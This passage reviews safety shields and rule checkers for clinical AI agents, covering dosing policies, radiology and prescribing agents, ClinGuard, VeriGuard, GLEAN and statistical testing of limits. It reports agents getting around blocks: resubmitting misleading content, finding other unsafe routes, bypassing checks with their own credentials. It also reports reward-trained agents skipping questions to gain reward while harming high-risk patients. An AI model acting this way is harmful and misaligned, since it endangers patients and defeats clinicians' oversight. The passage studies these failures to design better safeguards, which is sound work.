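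When every action in the agent's ranking is unsafe, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues picks an arbitrary safe one. This is good enough for a water valve, but for a patient, clinicians should choose the fallback for each device. A ventilator can usually keep its present settings until a doctor arrives. A vasopressor pump should also keep its rate, since stopping the drug suddenly could make blood pressure collapse. An insulin pump should normally stop giving extra doses, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for many hours can become dangerously ill. Each fallback therefore needs a time limit, a call to a named clinician, and a second call if nobody answers. Language-model agents, which act through commands in clinical software, need other fallbacks.

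### How often the shield intervenes

Frequent corrections by a shield suggest a problem, perhaps with the agent, the rule or the sensor, but the rate means little without a baseline. In the diabetes simulator, the predictive shield intervened on 28 to 34% of decisions for the seven competent algorithms, but on only 17% for PCPO, by far the worst. A reviewer who looked only at that rate would have picked the most dangerous agent as the safest. The fixed rules intervened most often for PCPO, on 31% of decisions, compared with 19 to 26% for the other algorithms.

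A hospital can measure the usual rate of blocked actions during testing and look for changes. Suppose the shield normally blocks nine of the unit's 180 daily ventilator decisions. If the decisions were independent, twenty or more blocks would happen by chance on fewer than one day in 500. In practice, one unusual patient can account for most of the blocks, so the log should record the patient and the rule for each one. It should also record the size of the correction, so that reviewers can distinguish a routine dose cut, such as 0.6 units to 0.5, from an unusual one, such as 5 to 0.5.

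A sudden fall in the rate of blocked actions deserves as much attention as a sudden rise. If a glucose sensor sticks at 130 while the patient's true level drops, the shield keeps approving small insulin doses that it should block, and the log shows fewer blocked doses than usual.

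## Checking the actions of language-model agents in clinics

A dosing policy produces a number that a filter can compare with a limit, whereas a language-model agent produces text, including commands to clinical software such as renewing a prescription or saving a report. Developers usually start by writing the rules into the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every task.

A rule in a prompt is not a hard constraint, because the model picks each word from a probability distribution and the rule only shifts the probabilities. It acts like the finite penalties in the diabetes shield, except that the size of the penalty is unknown. If an agent writes 200 orders a day and obeys a prompt rule in 99.5% of them, it breaks the rule about once a day. Everything else the model reads, including letters and messages written by strangers, also shifts the probabilities and can weaken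 the rule's effect.

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, gave six agents the same prompt, which told them to cite the current version of each document, keep the source's degree of certainty, and file a query when the records could not settle a question. With only this prompt and ordinary access controls in place, the agents still put at least one seriously wrong statement into a simulated record in 19.4% of runs. Some of these errors were misjudgements that better wording might not have prevented, and others were omissions. In one run the scan showed an unexpected clot in the lung that nobody had reported to the referring doctor, and the agent finished without filing the query that the written task policy required.

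Telling an agent that it has broken a rule is also less effective than blocking the forbidden action. In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) attacked agents with malicious instructions and compared several responses to a forbidden action. Attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time when the software only named the broken rule and asked for a new plan, but none succeeded when it also blocked the forbidden tool call.

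The check therefore belongs between the agent's proposal of an action and its execution, where software can refuse a command regardless of what the model has written. This works only if every command must pass through the check. An agent with its own password for the prescribing system can bypass it.

### One renewal, from proposal to verdict

Suppose an agent handles repeat prescriptions, as in the Utah pilot, and a patient asks for a metformin refill. The hospital's rules forbid the drug when kidney function (eGFR) is below 30, cap the dose at 1,000 mg a day when eGFR is between 30 and 45, and require an eGFR result from the past year.

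1. The agent fills in a form with fixed fields: the patient, metformin, 1,000 mg, twice a day, 90 days. It cites an eGFR of 62 from an old letter. If a field is missing or has the wrong type, the software rejects the form immediately.
2. The checking software fetches the facts itself. The laboratory system has an eGFR of 38 from last week.
3. The software evaluates the rules. At 38, the proposed 2,000 mg a day is twice the cap.
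4. The software gives its verdict. Here it returns the form with the reason, and the agent can propose 500 mg twice a day, which goes through the whole check again. With a recent eGFR of 62 the software would have accepted the first proposal. With 27, or no recent result, it would have sent the case to a doctor.

The second step matters most because, if the software had relied on the agent's figure of 62, the patient would have received double the permitted dose even though every rule worked correctly.

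Letting the agent correct its own actions is more debatable. Halving a dose is a treatment decision, so a hospital might well send that to a doctor too and let the agent correct only clerical errors, such as a missing duration. The number of attempts also needs a limit, because an agent that can keep trying may eventually find a wording that passes for the wrong reason. Eminovic and colleagues allowed two revisions of each blocked action. If a new laboratory result has arrived since the last check, the software must check the action again before executing it, and it must execute exactly the version that passed.

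### Eleven rules in a simulated radiology department

The radiology study is the fullest test so far of such a check in a clinical setting. The agents wrote summaries of who had been told about a finding, drafts for tumour boards (meetings that plan cancer treatment), and updates on recommended follow-up scans. Three radiologists revised 48 invented cases and agreed on the correct handling of each. Forty-three of the cases also had a second version, which added a plausible but misleading statement to an outside document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the chest.

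Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three arrangements, for a total of 1,638 runs. The first arrangement had only access controls. The second added eleven fixed rules, which checked, for example, that a cited document existed, was the current version and belonged to the same patient and examination, and that a claimed telephone call appeared in the record. The third added a language model, Gemma-4-31B, that compared each action with the records after it had passed the rules. Software without a language model scored the results.

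| | Access controls only | With rules | With rules and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a serious error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| … with consistent records | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| … with a misleading document | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Actions blocked | 0 | 196 | 595 |
| Blocked wrongly | 0 | 125 (64%) | 404 (68%) |
| Average agent time per run | 156 s | 167 s | 185 s |

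The times are simple averages over the six agents and exclude the checker's own time. Four of the agents ran through paid services, which charged between 1.8 and 7.6 US cents a run. The charge for each of these four varied by at most 1.5 cents between arrangements. The checker ran on the hospital's own server.

Together, the two safeguards removed about a third of the serious errors, a fall of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 3.0 to 9.5). The rules alone accounted for 2.8 points, but they may have had no effect, since the interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5. These figures are averages over all the agents, from an exploratory analysis, and the benefit was not clear for any single agent.

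The choice of agent mattered more. With only access controls in place, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made serious errors in 7.3% of its runs and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. A Claude model helped draft the cases, which may have favoured Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The eleven rules, though correct, achieved so little because most of them check where a statement comes from. For example, the letter that puts a collapsed lung on the left, when the department's own report records it on the right, exists, is current, and belongs to the patient, so a statement that cites it can pass. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that contained one, equally often with and without a serious error, and 58% of the wrong statements in those runs cited it. For two of the agents, replacing the checker with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not reduce errors further. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging statements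 that conflict with another source. This seems the right kind of rule, since software can detect a disagreement about left and right without knowing which document is correct.

A single rule caused half of the wrong blocks (63 of 125) by rejecting any claim about status that nobody had written a check for. Refusing by default is the safe choice, but every gap in the rules then leads to wrong blocks. The agents could revise and resubmit, so the wrong blocks did not visibly reduce the number of completed tasks. If each wrong block had gone to a radiologist instead, the third arrangement would have produced about three needless referrals for every four tasks.

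Of 170 runs with at least one correct block, 41 still ended with a serious error, for instance because the agent deleted the blocked claim and resubmitted the misleading content around it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work outside medicine, describes a more extreme case. Software blocked 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. That finding comes from one study and needs replication, but it is a good reason to judge a filter by how many tasks agents complete safely and correctly, as well as by how many unsafe actions it blocks.

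### ClinGuard: rules with versions

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checking layer in which every rule has an identifier, a version number, a named owner and its own tests. A hospital that changes its metformin cap in March can then still tell which cap applied to an order in February. The unit of work is a transaction, a change in one patient's care with stated preconditions and a stated completion condition. For example, a referral to a nursing home stays open until the home accepts or declines, even if the agent has written "referral sent".

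Each proposal goes through five gates, which check whether the agent has permission, whether every claim points to a source, whether the rules for this pathway allow the step, whether the proposal is complete and consistent, and who is responsible and has to sign. The verdict is to approve, revise, veto or escalate the proposal. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them.

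The software checks the proposed action against a frozen copy of the patient's data and records the copy's hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. It also authorises the hash of the exact action, so nobody can change an approved order undetected before it is carried out. Each log entry contains the hash of the previous entry, which exposes later edits. A person with enough access could still replace the whole log and the tool that verifies it, so Wu and colleagues also require the hospital to deposit the latest hash with an outside witness.

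This design can guarantee that the same data and rule versions always produce the same verdict, and that no order goes through without a verdict. The second guarantee again depends on the agent having no other way to place orders. Neither guarantee ensures that the rules are good. When a fact has to come from free text, ClinGuard treats a low-confidence reading as uncertain and does not approve an order based on it.

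The only test so far was in a laboratory. Wu and colleagues planted five kinds of fault in proposals, such as an invented policy number, out-of-date patient data or a half-finished step reported as done. A fault counted as caught only if the right check fired on the faulty proposal and not on the original. The checks caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in records derived from real patients. Most of the misses in the synthetic records occurred because the originals already lacked a required form, so the check for missing documents fired on both versions. The checks added about a tenth of a second to transactions of around 25 seconds.

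But no transaction in the test reached approval, partly because the data lacked forms that the rules required. The test therefore shows that ClinGuard can refuse bad proposals. It does not measure how often ClinGuard would approve good ones, which is the greater concern given the radiology results.

### VeriGuard: code with a proof

VeriGuard offers a stronger guarantee about a smaller thing. A user states a rule in plain language. A language model then writes two items, a short program that allows or denies an action and a set of conditions that the program must meet. Other steps ask the user about ambiguities and run ordinary tests. Finally a verifier called Nagini tries to prove the statement

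{Pre} p {Post},

which means that if condition Pre holds before program p runs, condition Post holds afterwards.

For the metformin rule, Pre could require eGFR and dose to be numbers of zero or more. Post could require that the program answer "allow" only if eGFR is at least 30 and either eGFR is above 45 or the daily dose is at most 1,000 mg. Suppose the program compares the single dose, instead of the daily dose, with the 1,000 mg cap. A tester who tried only once-daily prescriptions would miss the error. The verifier has to consider every possible input, so the proof fails, and the verifier can return a counterexample, such as 1,000 mg twice a day at an eGFR of 38. The language model then repairs the program.

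A successful proof guarantees that the program meets its conditions for all inputs that satisfy Pre. But a language model also wrote the conditions, so they may not express what the user wanted, and Miculicich and colleagues accept that a person has to check them. On one benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, only 25 to 34% of language-model translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the inputs are correct. When the system runs, another language model reads the agent's text and fills in the program's arguments. If it enters the patient's age, 66, as the eGFR, the proven program allows the full dose.

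In the one medical test, an agent answered questions about intensive-care databases, and VeriGuard had to deny any answer that the user's role did not permit. It made every decision correctly, compared with 81.0% for hand-written rules. The test covered access control, where the facts are roles and table names, and nobody has shown the same accuracy for treatment decisions.

It is also unclear how much the proof contributed elsewhere. In the attack tests, a language model that judged each action against the policy also stopped every attack. Agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard than with this judge, 63.3% compared with 40.2% for one of the models. In the paper's breakdown, successful attacks fell to zero before the proof step was added. A proof is still useful for a rule that will run a million times, because it can exclude rare errors that a benchmark would never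 reveal.

### GLEAN: a probability in place of a verdict

Many guideline recommendations are too loose for either approach. A guideline on diverticulitis describes typical pain, fever and scan findings, but a patient can have the disease without showing every one of these signs. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) presents GLEAN, which grades how well an agent's diagnosis agrees with the guidelines.

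After each step of the work-up, a language model answers whether the step fits the guideline. Its score s is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the total for "yes" and "no". GLEAN adds the scores up as

S = Σ 0.5ᵀ⁻ᵗ log(sₜ / (1 − sₜ)),

where T is the last step, so each step counts half as much as the one after it. Suppose the history scores 0.8, the physical examination 0.3 and the scan 0.9. The logarithms are 1.39, −0.85 and 2.20, and the weighted sum is 0.35 − 0.42 + 2.20 = 2.12. A simple statistical model, fitted to 100 diagnoses whose correctness was known, turns the sum into a probability. If it left the sum unchanged, the result would be 1/(1 + e⁻²·¹²), or 89%. The full version combines three guidelines. For uncertain cases it consults another and also checks how well the evidence would fit competing diagnoses.

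The tests used hospital records for three abdominal diseases. With the larger of two agents, a correct diagnosis scored higher than an incorrect one 99% of the time for diverticulitis, 96% for cholecystitis and 91% for pancreatitis. When the same model judged the diagnosis without guidelines, the figures were 74 to 79%. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 cases rated the tool's usefulness at 4.67 out of 5.

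GLEAN gives no guarantee about any individual patient. Even if its scores were perfectly calibrated, one in twenty diagnoses scored at 95% would be wrong. In the pancreatitis cases, 28% of the diagnoses in the more confident half were wrong, probably because the test set for that disease contained more wrong diagnoses than right ones. Such scores are useful for deciding which cases a doctor should see, but they should never be used to allow an action that a rule forbids.

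### Agents that learn to stop asking

All these checks leave the agent unchanged. Developers could instead train it to follow the rules by building them into its reward. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, show how this can go wrong when an agent must decide what to ask before acting.

They built three simulators, for prescription renewals, acute chest or abdominal pain, and doses of anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots). The agent, a small medical language model, can ask about one finding at a time or commit to an action. Its reward is

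R = U − 0.03n,

where U is the value of the action for the patient's true condition, which the agent can't see, and n is the number of questions. Because the simulators are simple, Murphy and Saenz could calculate the best possible sequence of questions for every case.

In one emergency, the best policy asks four questions, starts emergency treatment and earns a reward of 0.83. The trained agent most often asked one question, admitted the patient without emergency treatment and earned 0.17. Such an agent can still earn a higher average reward. Two of the 60 test cases were high-risk patients. Suppose the other 58 would get the same decision after one question as after four. Asking three fewer questions then adds 0.09 to the reward for each of those 58, or 5.2 in total, and subtracts 0.66 for each of the two emergencies, or 1.3 in total. The average reward rises by 0.065, even though neither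 high-risk patient gets emergency treatment.

The results for acute pain follow this pattern. Training raised the average reward from 0.251 to 0.285 but lowered the average reward for high-risk patients from 0.160 to 0.098. It also cut the number of questions from 2.5 to 1.8, while the best policy asks about 3.9. The effect was larger for prescription renewals, where the agent had first learned careful questioning from examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its overall reward from 0.318 to 0.431, but cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3 and its reward for high-risk patients from 0.195 to 0.032, below the untrained model's.

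With anticoagulants, even the high-risk score was misleading. For patients at high risk of a clot, the reward rose from 0.396 to 0.627 while the agent asked half as many questions. Murphy and Saenz read the conversations and found that the agent dosed aggressively on very little information. Aggressive dosing looks very effective in patients who are likely to clot, but it harms those who are likely to bleed.

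One fix is to reward useful questions. Murphy and Saenz added a bonus for each question in proportion to how much it reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In acute pain, this raised the average to 0.313 and brought the high-risk score back to 0.157, about where it had started. In the anticoagulant task, the result depended on the weight given to the bonus. The agent asked 1.2 questions at a weight of 0.03 and 2.7 at 0.1, which was close to the best policy. At 0.2 it asked 4.1 and its reward fell. The middle value makes sense because a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 units and carried a penalty of 0.03, so the weight has to be at least 0.09 for the bonus to offset the penalty. A hospital could not calculate this weight the same way because it has no simulator.

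Some of the evidence is weak. The high-risk groups contained two, six and seven patients, only the acute-pain comparison was repeated over several training runs, and the simulators treat findings as either present or absent. The mechanism doesn't depend on those details, though. As with the penalty in the AI Clinician study, an agent may break a rule built into its reward if doing so gains more reward than it loses.

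When software enforces the rule "know the kidney function before renewing" at the moment the agent tries to act, the agent cannot trade the rule off against other goals. The software fetches the test result itself and blocks the renewal if there is none. Facts that only the patient can supply, such as vomiting or a new side effect, need a further rule that the form must link to the patient's own answer. Otherwise, an agent trained to ask fewer questions might fill in the field without asking. These rules enforce only the questions that somebody has listed, so a reward for good questioning is still useful for the rest.

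### Advice in sentences and facts from text

Rules work well for prescriptions because the form allows few ways to write one. Suppose the software refuses to renew metformin, and the agent writes to the patient, "Carry on with your usual tablets until you see the doctor." If the patient has tablets left at home, this has much the same effect as a renewal, but the message has no dose field and the rules about renewals don't apply to it.

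Software can check such a message only after something has turned its sentences into facts. The rule base for mental-health chatbots used a language model for this and blocked many harmless replies. VerClin doesn't check its final answers. It is safer for hospitals to have software generate routine messages from the approved order, using wording that a pharmacist has written, and to have a clinician read any other message before it goes out.

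The radiology rules also covered only the structured statements, although agents could add free text to their reports. Eminovic and colleagues searched the free text from runs where the rules had found no serious error. They read the 137 sentences that looked suspicious and found no serious errors in them. That is reassuring for short notes attached to a form, but an agent that answers patients' questions writes almost entirely in free text.

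Wrong facts are harder to contain because they also affect structured actions. Fetching data directly from hospital systems avoids misreadings by a language model, but those systems also contain errors. If a specialist stopped metformin in March and recorded it only in a letter, the medication list still shows the drug as current, and the check will approve the renewal. A language model that reads the letters might detect this, but it might also misread another patient's letter and block a drug that the patient needs. If the model finds a conflict between a letter and the medication list, the sensible response is to send the case to a person, with the letter attached.

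## Testing whether the limits hold

A hospital that says its agent's limits work may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence. For the cap of 8 mL/kg on a ventilated patient's breath, the claims are:

- The rule is clinically right. Larger breaths do these patients more harm than good, which only clinical research and specialists' judgement can establish.
- The code matches the rule. Clinicians and programmers can check this by working through example patients, searching for contradictions and sometimes proving the code correct.
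- The agent cannot act against the code. Testers have to try to get a forbidden breath past the filter, with faulty sensors and missing data as well as good readings, and count what gets through.
- Patients do better with the agent than without it. That takes a comparison of outcomes.

Strong evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. For example, an agent that set every patient's tidal volume to 4 mL/kg would never exceed the cap, but many of those patients would retain too much carbon dioxide.

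### Model checking a sepsis policy

Testers usually have to sample an agent's behaviour, but if the patient model has few enough states, a program called a model checker can calculate the probability of each outcome exactly. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives a toy example. Treatment A saves 30% of patients immediately and moves the other 70% to a second state, from which 80% survive, so survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Under treatment B, 40% move to the second state and the rest die, so survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. When a policy fixes the treatment in every state, the checker has one such equation per state and solves them together. It can also calculate the probability that a policy ever breaks a rule.

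Gross applied this to a sepsis model with 717 states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, built from the records of about 17,000 patients. In this model, 87.51% of patients survive under the best possible policy and 63.3% under the worst. Gross's trained policy matches the best one. This is unsurprising, because it began as a copy of that policy, and during further training a shield that enforced no clinical rule replaced any action that was not optimal.

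Checking a limit on the agent's actions is easy in a model of this size. Software compares the agent's action in every state with the rule. The check uses none of the estimated probabilities, so its result holds even if the patient model is wrong. But each clinical state is the average of a cluster of patients, and Gross's policy is a neural network that takes 47 measurements as input. A real patient's measurements would match none of those averages exactly, so the check would not cover the network's dose for that patient.

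The calculation can also identify limits that no agent could keep. In this model, at least 52.7% of patients reach a state in the lowest quarter for blood pressure, whatever treatment they receive. If a rule forbade entering these states, any agent would break it for more than half its patients.

Gross also tested what the policy relies on by removing one measurement at a time and recalculating survival. The volume of fluid given in the previous four hours mattered most, and a second test ranked it as the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. The network, which was only given 716 clinical descriptions, may instead use the last dose to tell them apart. Either use of the last dose could fail with real patients, a risk that doesn't show in the survival figure.

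All the survival figures depend on the patient model. In the toy example, if survival from the second state is really 60%, the exact answer for treatment A falls from 86% to 72%. The worst-case survival figure of 63.3% looks too high, because a policy that chose the most harmful dose at every step would surely kill more than 37% of septic patients. The model comes from the records of doctors who were trying to help, so it contains little information about deliberately bad treatment.

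### How much a clean record proves

Most agents are too large for model checking, so testers run them and count breaches. Suppose they see none in n decisions. If each decision independently has a probability p of a breach, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

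For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared during a drug's trials.

A run of 3,000 clean decisions therefore supports a breach rate of no more than 0.1%. The unit with 180 ventilator decisions a day would collect them in 17 days, but a 0.1% rate would still mean a breach every five or six days. A bound of 1 in 100,000 needs 300,000 clean decisions, which would take the same unit more than four and a half years. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the number of decisions rises to 460,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the general formula because 95% is not always the right level.

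The bound also assumes that testers would have noticed a breach. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a report of zero events means little unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the log records only half of all breaches, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The assumption most likely to fail in a hospital is that decisions are independent. Suppose the 3,000 decisions came from 50 patients, with 60 decisions each, and a breach happens only when a patient's recorded height is wrong. The test then has only 50 independent cases, and the upper bound on the breach rate is about 6% of patients. Repeating one test case a thousand times adds no evidence if the software always gives the same answer. Twenty units of this size could collect 300,000 decisions in 12 weeks, but a faulty update might reach all twenty on the same night, so their breaches would not be independent.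 The count has to start again when builders change the agent, the rules or the sensors.

Each patient group needs its own bound on the violation rate. If 150 of the 3,000 decisions concerned patients on dialysis, finding no violations among those 150 supports a bound no tighter than 2%.

A hospital cannot show that a limit is absolute just by counting violations. The argument has to rest mainly on the code and on the absence of any way around the limit. Counting is still necessary because it tests what a proof assumes, such as working sensors and a working connection to the ventilator.

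### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Before an agent has treated anyone, researchers can only estimate how its patients would fare. Off-policy evaluation does this with the records of patients whom doctors treated. Importance sampling, the method at issue in the dispute over the AI Clinician, gives each patient the weight

w = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_d(aₜ|sₜ),

where π is the agent's policy, π_d is the doctors', and the product runs over all the patient's decisions.

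Suppose an agent always gives a low dose, and the records contain three patients who each had two reviews.

| Patient | Recorded doses | Doctors' chance of a low dose at each review | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low, low | 80% | (1/0.8)² = 1.56 | survived |
| B | low, high | 80% | 0 | died |
| C | low, low | 10% | (1/0.1)² = 100 | survived |

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the estimated survival rate is (1.56 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 34, which is 3,400%. With enough patients such errors cancel out, but three are too few. The usual fix is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which changes the estimate to 100%. If patient C had died, it would have been 1.5%, so the result depends almost entirely on one patient. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is 1.03 patients.

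The same thing happens with thousands of real records. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) evaluated a learned sepsis policy on data from 19,275 patients, with scores that could only range from −100 to 100. The unrepaired estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than that. Repaired estimates stayed in a sensible range but were still too uncertain to clearly distinguish the agent from a policy that chose doses at random or one that gave no treatment.

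The method is weakest for actions that doctors seldom take, and limits mostly concern such actions. If doctors exceed 10 mL/kg in 1% of similar cases and the agent always does, a matching history has a weight of 100 after one such decision and 10,000 after two. No history matches if doctors never exceed it. When an agent makes a forbidden choice for 20% of patients and the records contain no example of that choice, the estimate comes entirely from the other 80%. The repaired method in effect assumes that the missing 20% do equally well, so the agent's score would be the same even if all of them died.

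The effective sample can be very small even when each patient's history contains few decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs that prevent clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with only two decisions per patient and six possible treatments. The effective sample was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients. Hybrid methods that add a predictive model give steadier estimates, but Riachi and colleagues note that these methods also depend on the effective sample size.

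Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which uses no weights. It trains a model Q to satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

so that the value of a recorded action equals its reward plus the predicted value of whatever the agent would do next. When the agent would do something that doctors rarely did, that prediction is largely a guess.

By this method the stroke agent appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 points, with a p-value of 0.0002. A standard check suggested that only a very powerful unrecorded factor could explain the result. But the reward came mainly from patients' disability after three months, which depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee then subtracted the disability predicted from each patient's condition on admission, and adjusted early deterioration the same way. The advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The correction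 may also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but that is too little to explain a fall of 75%. Even the original advantage equalled only about 0.06 of a point on a disability scale from 0 to 6.

### Ventilating 98 digital twins

Simulation lets testers see what happens after the agent's own choices, which old records cannot show. One kind of simulation is a digital twin, a computer model of an individual patient's body that uses equations to calculate the response to treatment. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used 98 twins calibrated on patients at Aachen's university hospital, with different lung stiffness, airway resistance and blood gases.

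Their agent learned from 11,585 patients in the Boston records. Every two hours it sets the oxygen, PEEP, breathing rate, inspiratory pressure and the ratio of breathing in to breathing out. Its conservative training penalises rare actions more strongly when the agent's uncertainty about the patient is high. The researchers ran the agent on the twins and checked three limits: arterial oxygen of at least 60 mmHg, carbon dioxide of at most 60 mmHg and peak airway pressure of at most 35 cmH₂O. They ran the same checks on three other learned policies and one taken from doctors' recorded choices. The table leaves out an ordinary double deep Q-network, which met all three limits only 22.4% of the time.

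| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation score | All three limits met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' agent | 0.87 | 48.0 |
| Doctors' recorded choices | 0.46 | 43.9 |
| BCQ, which stays close to recorded actions | 0.63 | 41.8 |
| DeepVent's method | 0.79 | 34.7 |

The percentages correspond to 47 of the 98 twins for the new agent and 43 for the doctors, a difference that could easily be chance. More importantly, the best agent missed at least one of the three limits more than half the time. The paper's full title uses "verification" to mean a test on simulated patients rather than a proof.

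The combined figure also mixes different kinds of limits. Blood gases depend on the patient's lungs, and for some twins no setting may achieve both targets. Peak pressure in this form of ventilation is roughly PEEP plus the inspiratory pressure. The agent sets both, so a simple action mask could always keep peak pressure within 35 cmH₂O. Yu and colleagues do not report the three limits separately, so a reviewer cannot tell how many failures such a mask would have prevented.

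DeepVent's method had the second-highest score on the old records but did worse than the doctors on the twins. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence against retrospective evaluation. It is suggestive, but the score combines survival, severity of illness and driving pressure (the rise in airway pressure during a breath), whereas the test on the twins measured blood gases and peak pressure. The twins also represent patients from a different hospital, and their equations may be wrong in ways that favour one policy.

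### How equal time steps distort the evidence

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it measured the same outcome both ways. It examined resampling, a routine step in preparing data. Doctors and nurses act at irregular times, but most learning programs expect decisions at regular intervals, so researchers average the records over blocks of, say, four hours, as the developers of the AI Clinician did. Of the 50 studies it reviewed, 43 used resampled data.

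Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 13:10 and raises the insulin at 13:24. If the program divides the record into four-hour blocks, it pairs the insulin for 12:00 to 16:00 with the glucose from 08:00 to 12:00. The high reading then appears to follow the extra insulin instead of prompting it. In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, more than 70% of such readings fell in the same block as the insulin change that followed, so their order was reversed, even with one-hour blocks.

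Frost and colleagues tested what this does to an agent in a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients. A trained program stood in for a competent clinician and adjusted insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The team then used three learning methods to train agents on the program's records, either with the original times or after resampling, and tested the agents on new virtual patients. All the agents trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the stand-in clinician, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original times. Fitted Q-evaluation on the averaged records had predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the clinician's. With the original times, its predictions for the two more advanced methods were fairly accurate.

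The trial's four-hour blocks were twice as long as the longest real gap between decisions, which made the test harsher than real conditions. But the stand-in clinician used only information in the records, which made it more lenient. Real doctors also act on things they never write down, so retrospective evaluation may be less accurate in a hospital, even with the original times.

Averaging also hides breaches. If a patient's glucose reads 55, 90, 130 and 125 mg/dL within one time block, the average is 100, so software that checks a rule against giving insulin below 70 will miss a dose given at 55. Any count of breaches should therefore use the original readings.

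### The Evidence Ladder

Each method misses different problems, so their order matters. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) arranges the evidence for a learned policy in six rungs. Researchers first justify the states, actions and reward, then check whether the records can support the comparison. Next, they estimate the policy's value, then stress-test it with different patients, rewards and conditions. Finally, they run prospective studies and continue monitoring after release.

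Gottesman and colleagues describe an agent that could decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and it did so noticeably more often than clinicians. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could give. When the researchers let it give fluids and vasopressors as well, the overuse disappeared. A cap on ventilation would have hidden the problem without fixing its cause, which was the lack of other treatments.

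For the tests themselves, Zhao recommends moving from replay and simulation to validation at another site, then to silent running, in which the agent receives live data but nobody acts on its output. Limited decision support and a controlled study follow. Applied to the cap on breath size, the main stages would work roughly like this:

| Stage | What testers can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
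| Replay on old records | Which proposed breaths the filter would have blocked | How the patients would have fared |
| Simulation | How often the filter steps in once the agent's own choices shape the patient's course | Whether real patients respond like simulated ones |
| Silent running | Whether heights, units and sensor readings reach the filter correctly | What follows from the agent's choices, because doctors still make the real ones |
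| Supervised use | How often doctors accept, change or ignore the advice | Whether the agent would be safe without them |
| Controlled trial | Whether patients do better on average | The rate of very rare breaches |

Zhao's ladder is one author's synthesis of the literature, and nobody has tested whether policies that advance through its stages do better in practice. It also deals mainly with whether a policy helps. Testers can check at the very beginning whether an agent can get past its filter, and have no reason to wait.

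### What trials on patients have found

Few learned treatment policies have reached patients. Of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review, 45 used only old records, two used a simulated trial, and three included a prospective trial with people. Those three trials tested insulin for type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and, in a pilot, digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. None of the review's sepsis or ventilation policies had gone beyond retrospective evaluation.

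The insulin study, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested its policy in stages, from simulation to a feasibility trial in 16 hospital patients. The patients' average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The trial had no control group, so some of that fall may have come from being in hospital under close attention. No patient had severe hypoglycemia, but with only 16 patients, the exact 95% upper bound on that risk is 17%.

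*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a larger trial from 2025, randomly assigned patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses from a machine-learning system or from physicians, without telling them which. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, patients in the system's group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range over five days, compared with 73.6% for patients treated by senior endocrinologists. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse for the system to 8.0 points better. This result met the trial's standard for showing that the system was no worse than specialists, but it does not show that the system was better.

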